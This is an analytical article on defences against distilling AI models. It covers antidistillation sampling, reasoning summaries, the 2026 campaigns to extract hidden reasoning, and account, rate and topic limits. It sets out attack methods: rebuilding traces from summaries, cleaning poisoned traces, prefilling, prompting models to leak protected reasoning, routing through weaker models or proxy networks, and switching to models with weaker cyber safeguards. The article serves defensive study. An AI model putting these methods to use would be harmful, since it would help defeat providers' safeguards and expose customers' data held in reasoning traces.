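| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

Every student did best with both distillation and further training, so a distiller who wants the best possible model has a reason to use both. Distilling first added 6 or 7 points for Llama and Gemma, but only about 1 point or less for the Qwen models. This matters for the tests of defences below, because a defence can't take away much of a benefit from a student that gained little from distillation.

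Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every comparison. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tended to write Python code and then make up its output. The made-up output was often correct, so reinforcement learning strengthened the habit. Distillation removed it because the teacher's traces contained no code. At 32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning scored 93.6% and a distilled one 91.4%, but another reinforcement learning model, trained on easier questions, scored only 85.1%. A distiller with a mediocre reinforcement learning setup might therefore depend on the teacher more than the table suggests.

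### pass@k

Distillation helps because it gives reinforcement learning more to work with, and a measure called pass@k captures this. Pass@k is the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At a large k, the measure shows which problems the model can solve at all, however rarely.

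Imagine a test with one easy problem and one hard one, and two students with these invented chances of success:

| Student | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| After distillation | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 99.7% |

The distilled student scores lower on an ordinary benchmark, but it is the better starting point for further training. Reinforcement learning rewards correct attempts, and the other student never solves the hard problem. *Didactic to Constructive* (2026) explains that when no attempt is correct, the reward and the gradient are both zero, so the model learns nothing from the hardest problems. The distilled student will solve the hard problem at least once in about a third of batches of eight attempts, which is enough to start learning from it.

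Javaheri and colleagues measured pass@k in real models by sampling 256 answers to each question. They found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than distillation did, while distillation raised pass@k more at high k.

Their explanation is that the two methods differ in how they treat solutions to which the student gives low probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is very large when the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher wrote, so the student learns to spread its probability over everything the teacher does. This is called mode-covering, and it also leads to some mistakes. Reinforcement learning is mode-seeking. It rewards all correct solutions equally, so a student with one reliable method loses no reward by neglecting the others. They prove versions of both claims under simplifying assumptions, but call the link to pass@k speculative.

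A student's accuracy just after distillation can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will do after further training. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, an abstract on the website of the ICML machine-learning conference, proposes judging defences by the student's performance over many attempts instead. That would take less compute than running reinforcement learning for every test, but it would only predict the result of that training.

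### Antidistillation sampling after reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues then tested antidistillation sampling, which shifts the teacher's choice of tokens towards those that should harm a student. They trained a Qwen2.5-0.5B student from a Qwen2.5-1.5B teacher with the sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal value. They repeated the two weaker settings with a Llama-3.2-3B student and a Qwen2.5-7B teacher. The table gives the students' average accuracy on the same three benchmarks.

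| Traces | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Llama, before RL | Llama, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Clean | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low poisoning | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Medium poisoning | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| High poisoning | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

The paper's main text is based on the Qwen results. Medium poisoning lowered the student's score by more than 7 points before reinforcement learning (RL in the table), but the gap was gone afterwards. The students with low and medium poisoning also finished slightly ahead of the one that had reinforcement learning alone. High poisoning left a lasting gap of 6 points, which Javaheri and colleagues attribute to a very bad teacher. They print an example of a heavily poisoned trace, which no provider could sell. It gives the price of a soda as 60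 cents, then 45 (the right answer is 90), and ends with instructions addressed to a maths teacher.

This is weaker evidence against the defence than it looks. Clean traces added only 0.3 points to the Qwen student's score after reinforcement learning, so the defence had almost no gain to prevent. The poisoned students also beat reinforcement learning alone by 1 point or less, and what seems to be the same clean setup varied by 1 point between comparisons, from 41.6% in the earlier one to 40.6% here. Minerva Math is the only benchmark on which all the lightly poisoned and clean students clearly beat reinforcement learning alone, by 2 to 3 points. On GSM8K, the student with clean traces scored 3 points lower than reinforcement learning alone.

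Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their Qwen models performed about the same after reinforcement learning whether or not they had been distilled first. Some Qwen models improve from this training even when the rewards are meaningless, so they used Llama for their tests of summaries.

The defence still worked on Llama after reinforcement learning. Low poisoning lowered the student's score by 1.4 points before reinforcement learning and 5.6 points after it, while medium poisoning lowered it by 4.5 points before and 6.5 after. Both poisoned students also finished below the student trained with reinforcement learning alone, without traces. That comparison may be unfair, because the score for reinforcement learning alone is identical to the one in the earlier experiment and so probably comes from a run on an easier set of questions.

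Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the Llama students did badly simply because they had a worse teacher. That could well be right, though the reason makes no difference to the distiller. It could be checked by comparing these students with students of a teacher made equally inaccurate by plain random sampling, as Savani and colleagues did.

So the experiments don't establish that reinforcement learning generally undoes antidistillation sampling. They do suggest that the defence has to make the teacher noticeably less accurate to work. With Llama, the student was unharmed until the teacher had lost about 10% of its accuracy.

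### A distiller who cleans up and asks again

Libon and colleagues attacked the same defence without reinforcement learning. They kept the original setup, with 5,231 GSM8K questions and the same teacher, proxy and student, and changed only what the distiller does. They looked at settings where the teacher still answers at least 70% of questions correctly. In the original test, a student distilled under the strongest of these settings scored lower than the undistilled student.

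Deleting repeated text was enough to bring the student back above that score at every such setting. The distiller would therefore gain from training on the traces after all. They also tried other ways to clean up the traces:

- GPT-4o mini picked out stray tokens for deletion. Combined with removing repetition, this reduced the student's loss to about the same size as the teacher's.
- Throwing away traces with wrong answers made little difference.
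- Deleting tokens that the student found improbable made things worse.

Next, they let the distiller ask a question again when the answer was wrong. At the three lightest settings, an average of two requests per question brought the student's accuracy almost up to that of a student trained on ordinary samples. The distiller needs a way to recognise wrong answers, which is easy with GSM8K and much harder with legal advice or an essay. But reinforcement learning also needs automatic checks, so distillers who plan to use it will usually have such checks.

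Libon and colleagues propose that a fair test should allow the distiller a "matched-utility budget", the number of requests an honest customer would need to get a correct answer to every question. If a weakened teacher were right 70% of the time on each attempt, the customer would need about 1.43 (1/0.7) attempts per question, and the distiller could make about 7,500 requests for the 5,231 questions. In practice some questions need far more attempts, so the real budget is larger. At the stronger settings in this range, this budget almost fully restored the student's accuracy. A defence that makes the teacher less reliable therefore gives the distiller an excuse to make more requests, because honest customers will also make more.

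They also tested an interface that lets customers write the first words of the response, known as prefilling. Starting every response with the word "First" raised the student's accuracy by about 5 points. After an ordinary opening word, the teacher is more certain about what comes next, and antidistillation sampling has trouble changing choices the teacher is certain about. A provider that tests the defence on a product without prefilling could therefore lose much of the protection by selling the same model through a product that allows it.

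They advise basing the distiller's budget on what a real attacker could afford, testing through the interface customers will have, and retesting whenever it changes. They set no limit on what the distiller does on its own machines, so a fair test by their rules should also allow reinforcement learning, although their own experiments stop after distillation.

Yash Savani, first author on the antidistillation sampling paper, had already co-written *Hiding in Plain Sight*, which proposed TARS as a less conspicuous alternative. TARS addresses part of the complaint about clean-up, but not the one about reinforcement learning.

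### Summaries after reinforcement learning

Reasoning summaries are a more important test than antidistillation sampling because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic actually use them. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak open model expand each summary into a full-length solution, then trained a student on the results. This resembles the Cornell Tech group's trace inversion, except that the expanding model needed no training of its own.

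They started with an open teacher, Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning, so that they could compare rebuilt traces with real ones. The student was Llama-3.2-3B.

| Training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces, before reinforcement learning | 33.4% | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Rebuilt traces, before reinforcement learning | 24.0% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
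| Full traces, after reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Rebuilt traces, after reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Full traces, after a second round of both | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
| Rebuilt traces, after a second round of both | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% |

Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on rebuilt traces scored lower than the student trained on clean traces on all three benchmarks. Afterwards, the two were about equal on the harder benchmarks, and both scored well above a student trained with reinforcement learning alone. This is the best evidence for the paper's main claim, because clean traces clearly helped this student model.

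The GSM8K results are less favourable. The student with rebuilt traces finished 12 points behind the one with full traces, and 4 points behind reinforcement learning alone. Javaheri and colleagues reasonably leave GSM8K out of their main comparison because a real distiller would want skill on hard problems. A second round of training on harder questions made up the deficit on GSM8K, but also opened a gap of about 2 or 3 points on the other two benchmarks. With a stronger student and harder questions, the full traces may be worth more than the first round suggests.

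Two controls support the result. When the weak model wrote solutions without seeing a summary, its text gave the student no benefit after reinforcement learning. When the student trained on the bare summaries, it gained no lasting benefit either. The summaries held the useful information, but the student could learn from it only after a model had turned it back into worked steps.

The team then applied the same method to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, giving the expanding model both the summaries and the final answers. For comparison, the team obtained the full hidden traces of the Claude and GPT models through an extraction attack that it had disclosed to the providers. Google had already blocked that attack, so there is no such comparison for Gemini.

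After reinforcement learning, students trained on the rebuilt traces did about as well on the harder problems as students trained on the full ones. Students trained on the full traces averaged 28.8% with GPT-5 mini as the teacher and 29.1% with Claude, compared with 24.3% for reinforcement learning alone. The open Qwen teacher, a free 14B model, had produced a better student than either, at 30.5%.

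The students were probably too small, and the questions too easy, to benefit from what the commercial models do best. Claude's median trace on these questions was only 175 tokens. For a question about the number of orders in which someone could eat seven pieces of fruit, Claude's summary contained the entire calculation, and GPT-5 mini's gave it several times. Summaries of short traces leave out very little, but summaries of the long traces that frontier models write on hard problems probably omit much more.

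Claude traces at the maximum reasoning effort, with a median length of 430 tokens, produced a marginally better student at about 2.6 times the API cost. That suggests some room for improvement, but leaves open whether rebuilt traces would remain competitive on problems that take tens of thousands of tokens.

### The dual-use argument

Javaheri and colleagues conclude from these tests that if a response contains the same information as the hidden trace, a model can use it to write an approximate trace. The approximation need not be faithful or even very good, because it only has to help the student solve a problem occasionally, and reinforcement learning will then improve the student further. A provider can stop this by removing information from its responses, but then honest customers lose that information too and may move to a competitor that supplies it. *The Distillation Game* starts from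 a similar tension, since the outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate.

The argument is strong for mathematics, where customers often want every step. It is weaker where a customer can use a conclusion without its derivation. Someone who asks a model to find the faulty line in a program may be happy with the line number, and a distiller learns much less from that than from the search that located it. Withholding information can therefore hurt the customer less than the distiller.

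The expanding model also has to be able to fill in the steps that a summary omits. A 3B model could expand summaries of school and competition problems. But if a summary of a research-level proof describes a step only as "bounded the error term", a weak model may not be able to reconstruct it, and a distiller who has a model that can reconstruct it has less need of the teacher.

Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments use mathematics and that they could run reinforcement learning only on models of up to 3 billion weights. Real distillers probably train models hundreds of times larger. The researchers expect the result to carry over to programming agents, whose intermediate messages reveal a lot even when the trace is hidden. OpenAI's study of cyber skills partly supports them, since, according to one account, the exact traces helped only at the largest budget after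 reinforcement learning.

A defence that a distiller can beat may still be worth having if beating it takes a lot of compute. Rebuilding the traces takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning, the most computationally demanding part of training after pretraining. The Oxford team had access to the national supercomputer Isambard-AI and still didn't have the resources for reinforcement learning on larger models. A small company or a hobbyist might have to stop after distillation, and at that stage the rebuilt traces were clearly worse than the real ones.

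For a large developer that would run reinforcement learning anyway, the defence adds only the extra training the student needs to catch up. The experiments don't measure this amount directly, but a second round was needed to restore the GSM8K score, which suggests it isn't always zero.

### Judging requests one at a time or together

Javaheri and colleagues call summaries and antidistillation sampling response-level defences because both treat each response separately, and they know of no other kind of defence in real-time use. In March 2026, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, revealed another example, a feature that silently adds fake tool definitions to the model's prompt. Libon and colleagues class it as a defence against distillation. Its purpose is presumably to contaminate any transcripts that a distiller collects.

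Response-level defences are still useful in some ways. Summarising a reasoning trace can keep passwords and other secrets in it from reaching customers, and it makes a distiller do extra processing. Refusing all questions on a topic can also be sensible when few honest customers need answers, as with Claude Fable 5 and cybersecurity.

A batch-level defence would examine many related requests together. A mathematician might ask for a single proof, but would be unlikely to send ten thousand requests that cover a mathematics syllabus in order. The provider could act against that pattern without making each answer worse, which avoids the dual-use problem. Javaheri and colleagues think this is the more promising direction, but they haven't built or tested such a defence. Published reports suggest that existing systems mostly identify distillation campaigns after they have happened. A campaign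 in progress is hard to spot when the distiller divides the requests among accounts in different places.

Batch-level defences could also help against attacks that involve no reasoning traces. A distiller can ask the teacher to grade a student's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The provider returns only a short verdict, so hiding the trace doesn't help. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a distiller can ask the model to explain its grading in detail, including how it finds errors and weighs criteria, and train on the explanation too.

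## Campaigns to extract hidden reasoning in 2026 and the providers' response

Reasoning rebuilt from summaries is only an approximation, and in 2026 some distillers tried to extract the real traces. According to The Indian Express, researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk showed in August that customers could recover hidden reasoning through the interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies changed those interfaces. By then OpenAI had stopped a campaign aimed at its models, though it did not describe it publicly until the end of September.

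### The July campaign

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. Traffic was light at first. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted about 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that matched an extraction pattern. It later found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users. It had stopped the activity by 28 July.

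OpenAI probably raised its count of suspicious users to 15,000 because it found users it had missed at first. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* attributes the larger figure to further investigation after the peak. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, instead describes the number as climbing, which would mean that the campaign almost quadrupled in three days.

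At the peak, each user sent fewer than four of these requests on average over two days. Many honest customers send more than that in an hour, so a per-account request limit would not have caught the campaign. OpenAI recognised it because thousands of accounts were sending similar prompts, which is the kind of evidence a batch-level defence would use.

OpenAI wrote that the operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning where the requester could read it, and that they did not crack its encryption or directly access a database or customers' stored chats. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate. OpenAI also did not identify the models the operators had targeted.

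Anthropic's risk report treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful distillation attack, provided the student improves. If most of the 16,000 requests worked, two days of traffic could have supplied a useful training set, but if one in a hundred worked, the operators got only 160 traces. Some of the light traffic in early July may have come from the academic researchers, who were running their own tests at about that time, rather than from distillers.

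OpenAI responded by banning or restricting fraudulent accounts and tightening its sign-up controls. It also closed a pathway that could have let someone who held another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents. That fix protected customers as well as OpenAI, since hidden traces can contain passwords and API keys, as the researchers had warned. These repairs and the August changes left at least one gap, which the security firm Xint reported and OpenAI fixed on 23 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

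### Moonshot AI and the evidence of copying

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to individuals associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to a single actor, and did not say how many of the 15,000 users it linked to Moonshot.

Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to add anything "for security reasons". That is reasonable, because explaining how it traced the accounts would help the next campaign hide, but it also means that nobody outside the company can check the claim. Anthropic's accusation in September that Moonshot had recovered Claude's hidden reasoning provides some corroboration. Two companies reaching the same conclusion from their own traffic is more convincing than one, but both compete with Moonshot and exchange information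 about distillation.

Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. At the time Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought it "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The denial was about K3 and came two months before OpenAI's accusation, so it doesn't directly address the claim that people linked to Moonshot tried to extract reasoning.

We also can't infer much about K3 from the July campaign. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to develop K3, but it also gives K3's release date as 16 July. The campaign peaked eight days later, so traces from the peak can't have gone into the released model. Only the light traffic of the first two weeks came before the release, and by then most of the training was probably over. Moonshot could still have used earlier material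 that OpenAI hadn't noticed, or saved the July traces for a later model.

The academic researchers instead looked for copying by comparing models' reasoning. On 90 questions, they gave open-weight models the first few words of proprietary models' hidden traces, and the open-weight models, particularly Kimi K3, then wrote similar reasoning. On certain prompts, K3's text was strikingly close to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, did not show this similarity to the Claude model.

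The results from the comparison models make it less likely that any capable model would reason the same way after the same opening words. However, the researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Moonshot could have trained K3 on Claude and GPT text that other people had collected and published, or on the output of a third model trained on such text. A match on certain prompts could also come from shared training data. But companies seldom release hidden traces, so a resemblance to them is harder to explain innocently than a resemblance to Claude's ordinary answers. The result is good reason for suspicion, but it can't show who collected the data or whether anyone broke a provider's terms.

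In November OpenAI also attributed some extraction attempts to DeepSeek, according to OKDIARIO. This is consistent with the August comparison, because that comparison was with Claude's reasoning and the attempts may have failed or supplied data for a later model.

### The defences OpenAI described in November

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. Three days later it published a post explaining how it protects their reasoning and reporting its study of cyber skills. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, from IT之家, gives one of the fuller accounts of the defences.

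OpenAI first trained the models to recognise and refuse adversarial requests for their reasoning. Such training tends to be imperfect, because a model can learn to refuse the attacks it has seen and still fail to recognise a new one.

For this reason OpenAI also uses separate classifiers, which check the request for signs of an attack and the response for leaked reasoning. An output classifier can catch a leak even when the request looked harmless. It is hard to combine with streaming, because the customer sees the answer as the model writes it, and text already sent can't be taken back. After the July campaign, OpenAI added checks that detect and hold streamed output that might expose reasoning.

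The other two defences are rules in the API, so they don't depend on recognising an attack. GPT-6.2's encrypted reasoning is tied to the conversation that produced it. If the customer's software changes an earlier message, the API discards any reasoning that came after that message. Anthropic instead rejects the whole request by default on its newest models.

OpenAI also bars older models with weaker safeguards from reading the reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Without this rule, a distiller could extract the reasoning through the least protected model able to read it, even if the new models refused to reveal it. The restriction should also remain effective longer than refusal training, because a distiller can't use prompts to override an API rule.

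### The test and its limits

OpenAI tested the defences with six automated attackers, language models that tried to extract the reasoning and adjusted their approach based on the responses. The test was black-box, so the attackers had access only to the system's outputs. The figures below are average success rates.

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
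|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Extraction success fell by a factor of 270 for earlier reasoning and by a factor of about 25 for current reasoning. The API rules probably explain much of the difference, because they can make earlier reasoning unreadable to the model. A model has to read its current reasoning to answer, so only the refusal training and the classifiers can protect that reasoning.

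These are large improvements, and a test with attackers who adapt is much better than one that repeats a fixed list of known attacks.

One attacker may have done much better than the others, which the averages would not show. If OpenAI weighted all six equally, an average of 0.2% could mean that one succeeded 1.2% of the time and the other five never did. For current reasoning, the best attacker could have reached 5.4%. A real distiller would use the best method it could find, so the strongest attacker's result is more useful than the average.

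Even a low success rate might yield a training set if the distiller could make enough attempts. If the rates apply to single requests, collecting 10,000 traces would have taken about 18,500 attempts at 54.0% but would take 5 million at 0.2%. At the price the Cornell Tech group paid for GPT-5.4 mini's responses, 5 million requests would cost about $87,000, and Astra presumably costs more. A large developer could afford this, but hiding 5 million similar requests would be much harder, so the low success rate helps OpenAI mainly by making a campaign easier to notice.

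The starting figure of 54.0% is for GPT-6 Astra "with its original safeguards". OpenAI had since fixed the gap that Xint reported seven weeks after Astra's launch, and it says it is now adding some of the upgrades to Astra too. By November, customers were therefore probably using a safer version than the one tested, and the improvement over the live product was probably smaller than the table suggests. However, Astra came out after the August changes. If its original safeguards included them, those changes had stopped the researchers' attacks but not an attacker who tried new ones.

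OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so the test can't separate the effect of the refusal training from that of the classifiers or the API rules. OpenAI also ran the test internally and chose the attackers. Tom's Hardware reported in September that OpenAI had not yet given versions of its models hosted by partner companies the same protections as its own products. A low rate on OpenAI's own API would offer little protection if a distiller could use a partner's API instead.

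More importantly, the test measures whether an attacker can recover the model's own reasoning, not how much a student model learns. An attacker can rebuild traces using only the answers and summaries the API returns, so this method would work as well against GPT-6.2 Astra as against any other model that returns similar summaries.

### Costs to honest developers

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes when honest customers lose reasoning under the new rules. The API drops it when the software edits earlier messages, when a conversation moves to an older model version, or when the end user's account or organisation changes. The model then gives worse answers or repeats work, and the developer pays for the extra tokens.

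An assistant that orders office supplies might receive a 20-page price list from a tool and work out that an order for 60 pens qualifies for a discount. If the developer's software then cuts the list down to the line about pens, to save tokens on later requests, the API discards the reasoning about the discount because an earlier message has changed. The assistant has to work out the discount again, possibly from a price list that no longer includes the discount rule.

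According to OpenAI, the edits that trigger the rule include shortening a tool's result, replacing older messages with a summary, and rewriting the developer's instructions. When the instructions change, OpenAI suggests adding a new message that asks the model to ignore the old ones. This keeps the reasoning, but the old instructions stay in the conversation, where they take up space and could still confuse the model.

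The limits on moving between models also cost money. A developer might want GPT-6.2 Astra to plan a task and a cheaper, older model to carry out the simple steps, but the older model wouldn't have the reasoning behind the plan unless the answer spelled it out. Similarly, a business that transfers a customer's conversation from one user's account to another would lose the reasoning. Developers can plan for these losses because the API rules are predictable, but a team that doesn't know the rules may notice only that its answers have got worse.

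False alarms are harder to plan for. An accountant might reasonably ask a model to "show me exactly how you reached this figure", but the same request could be an attempt to extract its hidden reasoning. If the request is wrongly refused, the accountant gets no explanation. If an output classifier mistakes a detailed worked solution for leaked reasoning, a student may have the solution cut off halfway through.

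Even an accurate classifier would produce many false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is an extraction attempt, and that a classifier catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest requests. In a million requests, it would catch 99 attempts and flag about 1,000 honest requests, so about ten in eleven flags would be wrong. The success rates OpenAI published count only the attacks that got through, so a system that refused far too much could have scored just as well. To judge the defences, we would also need to know how often they refuse honest requests for explanations, preferably as measured by someone other than OpenAI.

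## Limits on accounts, request rates, regions and topics

A provider can also limit who may query its model, how often, from where and about what, without changing the model's responses. Anthropic has published the most detail on such limits, in its February, September and October 2026 reports on campaigns against Claude. It detected the campaigns itself and competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check most of its figures.

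### The campaigns Anthropic counted

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges (a request and its response) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected over 13 million of them, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A provider that tightens access a few weeks after a launch is therefore probably too late.

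Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. Some of Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff, and DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, but it says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms.

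Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, collected over 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the February total for three companies. The table shows the reported exchanges per account.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
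| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (February report) | over 16 million | about 24,000 | not stated | about 670 in total |
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 860 a day |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 280 a day |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 a day |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 a day |

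The Zhipu row assumes that Anthropic's two ten-day figures refer to the same period. The averages may also combine a few very busy accounts with many quiet ones. Still, the campaigns clearly differed in how many requests they sent per account. A limit of 500 requests a day per account would have kept Alibaba's accounts below their peak rate, but it probably would not have affected most of Moonshot's.

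### What a rate limit can do

The time a distiller needs depends on the number of traces wanted (N), the number of accounts (a) and the daily cap on each account (c):

days = N / (a × c)

Since tens of thousands of traces can be enough to train a student, 50,000 is a reasonable figure for illustration. If every request yields a usable trace, the collection takes this long:

| Accounts | 100 requests a day | 20 requests a day | 1 request a day |
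|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 day | 5 days | 100 days |
| 5,380 (Moonshot's network) | about 2 hours | about 11 hours | about 9 days |
| 24,000 (February total) | about 30 minutes | 2.5 hours | about 2 days |

Cutting the cap from 100 requests a day to 20 delays the collection by four days, and the distiller can avoid the delay by opening 2,000 more accounts. A distiller with a network the size of Moonshot's could finish the whole collection in under ten days even with a cap of one request a day, and hardly anyone would buy a product with that cap.

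A cap does more against the largest campaigns. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day over three months. Under a daily cap of 100 requests per account, it would have needed about 16,000 accounts, and under a cap of 20, about 82,000. Anthropic found nearly 5,000 accounts in the first of Alibaba's two main pools. But Anthropic says that, in its own research, distillation gave significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so a cap could shrink a campaign considerably without making it useless.

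Caps also slow the collection of agent transcripts, in which one task can take dozens of exchanges. If a programming session takes 30 exchanges, 50,000 sessions require 1.5 million exchanges, which would take 500 accounts a month if each were capped at 100 exchanges a day. This is a significant obstacle because the campaigns concentrated on programming and tool use.

Honest developers run agents too. An assistant that orders office supplies might make ten requests per order to check stock, compare prices and apply a discount, so a cap of 100 requests a day would stop it after ten orders. Testing the model once on the 500 questions of MATH-500 would take a researcher five days, or 25 days with a cap of 20. A distiller can spread its requests over thousands of accounts, whereas the developer and the researcher each have one.

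A provider can reduce this harm by raising the cap for accounts with a history of normal use and payment, which shifts the burden to new customers. Anthropic made a similar choice when it applied its preserved-thinking rule to new accounts first, because they have the highest concentration of abuse related to distillation. Distillers can partly get around this by using API keys stolen from established companies, whose accounts already have a trusted history.

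### Identity checks and regional bans

A provider can make it harder to open thousands of accounts by asking each customer to prove who they are. In February Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that distillers most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. By September it could also require identification when its systems detected signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it banned accounts that failed to provide it.

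Checking only suspicious accounts bothers fewer people than checking everyone, but it still affects some honest customers, such as a student on an educational account or a developer who connects from an unexpected country while travelling. These checks work poorly against stolen credentials, because the account belongs to a real person or company that can pass them.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, citing national security. The accused companies got access through proxy services, which resell Claude from accounts elsewhere. Most of the 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

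Banning the proxies' accounts one by one achieves little. Anthropic calls their networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each banned one. The networks also spread traffic across Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that resell its models. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them together. This is a form of the batch-level defence that Javaheri and colleagues recommend.

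It is hard for Anthropic to ban proxy networks without also cutting off their ordinary customers. One network in the February report ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. Some of those requests probably came from people in China who wanted to use Claude for normal work and had no permitted way to buy it. The regional ban sends these people to the same resellers as the distillers, which makes the distillers harder to detect.

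### Conversations collected from real users

Some resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors and used them for distillation. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the service was meant to harvest conversations, which seems likely, although selling access may also have been profitable.

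Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes passed their own customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using a Kimi or DeepSeek model, and the companies saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek selected users of programming tools such as Claude Code, whose requests are presumably useful for training a programming model. Anthropic attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their sessions through Claude.

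Rate limits and topic limits mostly miss data collection through resellers, because the requests come from customers with real problems. Each customer asks about a problem once, in their own words, so the request looks normal to the provider. The provider can only notice that the account belongs to a reseller, and it may not notice that if the account is valid and its usage is moderate.

Withholding the reasoning trace helps more against someone who buys customers' logs. A log contains only what the customer received, so the buyer gets the answers, tool calls and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. On Anthropic's newest models, any encrypted reasoning in the log is useless to the buyer, because the API ties it to the original account. These measures reduce the log's value even if the provider can't identify the buyer.

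The people whose conversations end up in these collections also lose privacy. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of users in the relayed traffic. In one case, an IT operator working with data from a Russian defence agency exposed live database credentials through DeepSeek. Anthropic knows this because the credentials reached its servers, which suggests how much a provider can learn about its customers when it investigates distillation.

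### Limits on one subject

A narrower limit covers only the topics where copying would do the most harm. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model at its launch, has stronger cybersecurity safeguards than the company's other models. By June 2026, Anthropic was rerouting flagged cyber and biology requests from Fable 5 to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and notifying the customer, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026).

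Anthropic's September report gives unusually direct evidence of how a distiller reacted to safeguards. Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai outside China, wanted cyber training data before it released GLM-5.3. It turned public collections of software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises and needed a strong model to solve them. It tried Fable first but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model. Anthropic says they chose these models because they considered the safeguards weaker. They mainly used the other developer's model to solve the exercises and Opus 4.6 to grade the solutions.

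The limit therefore protected Fable, but Zhipu still got its data. The Tribune reports that Anthropic later cited a US government centre's assessment that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. It is unclear how much of this ability came from distillation rather than Zhipu's own training. But if a distiller can switch providers within days, a safeguard on one model mostly shifts distillation to other providers' models.

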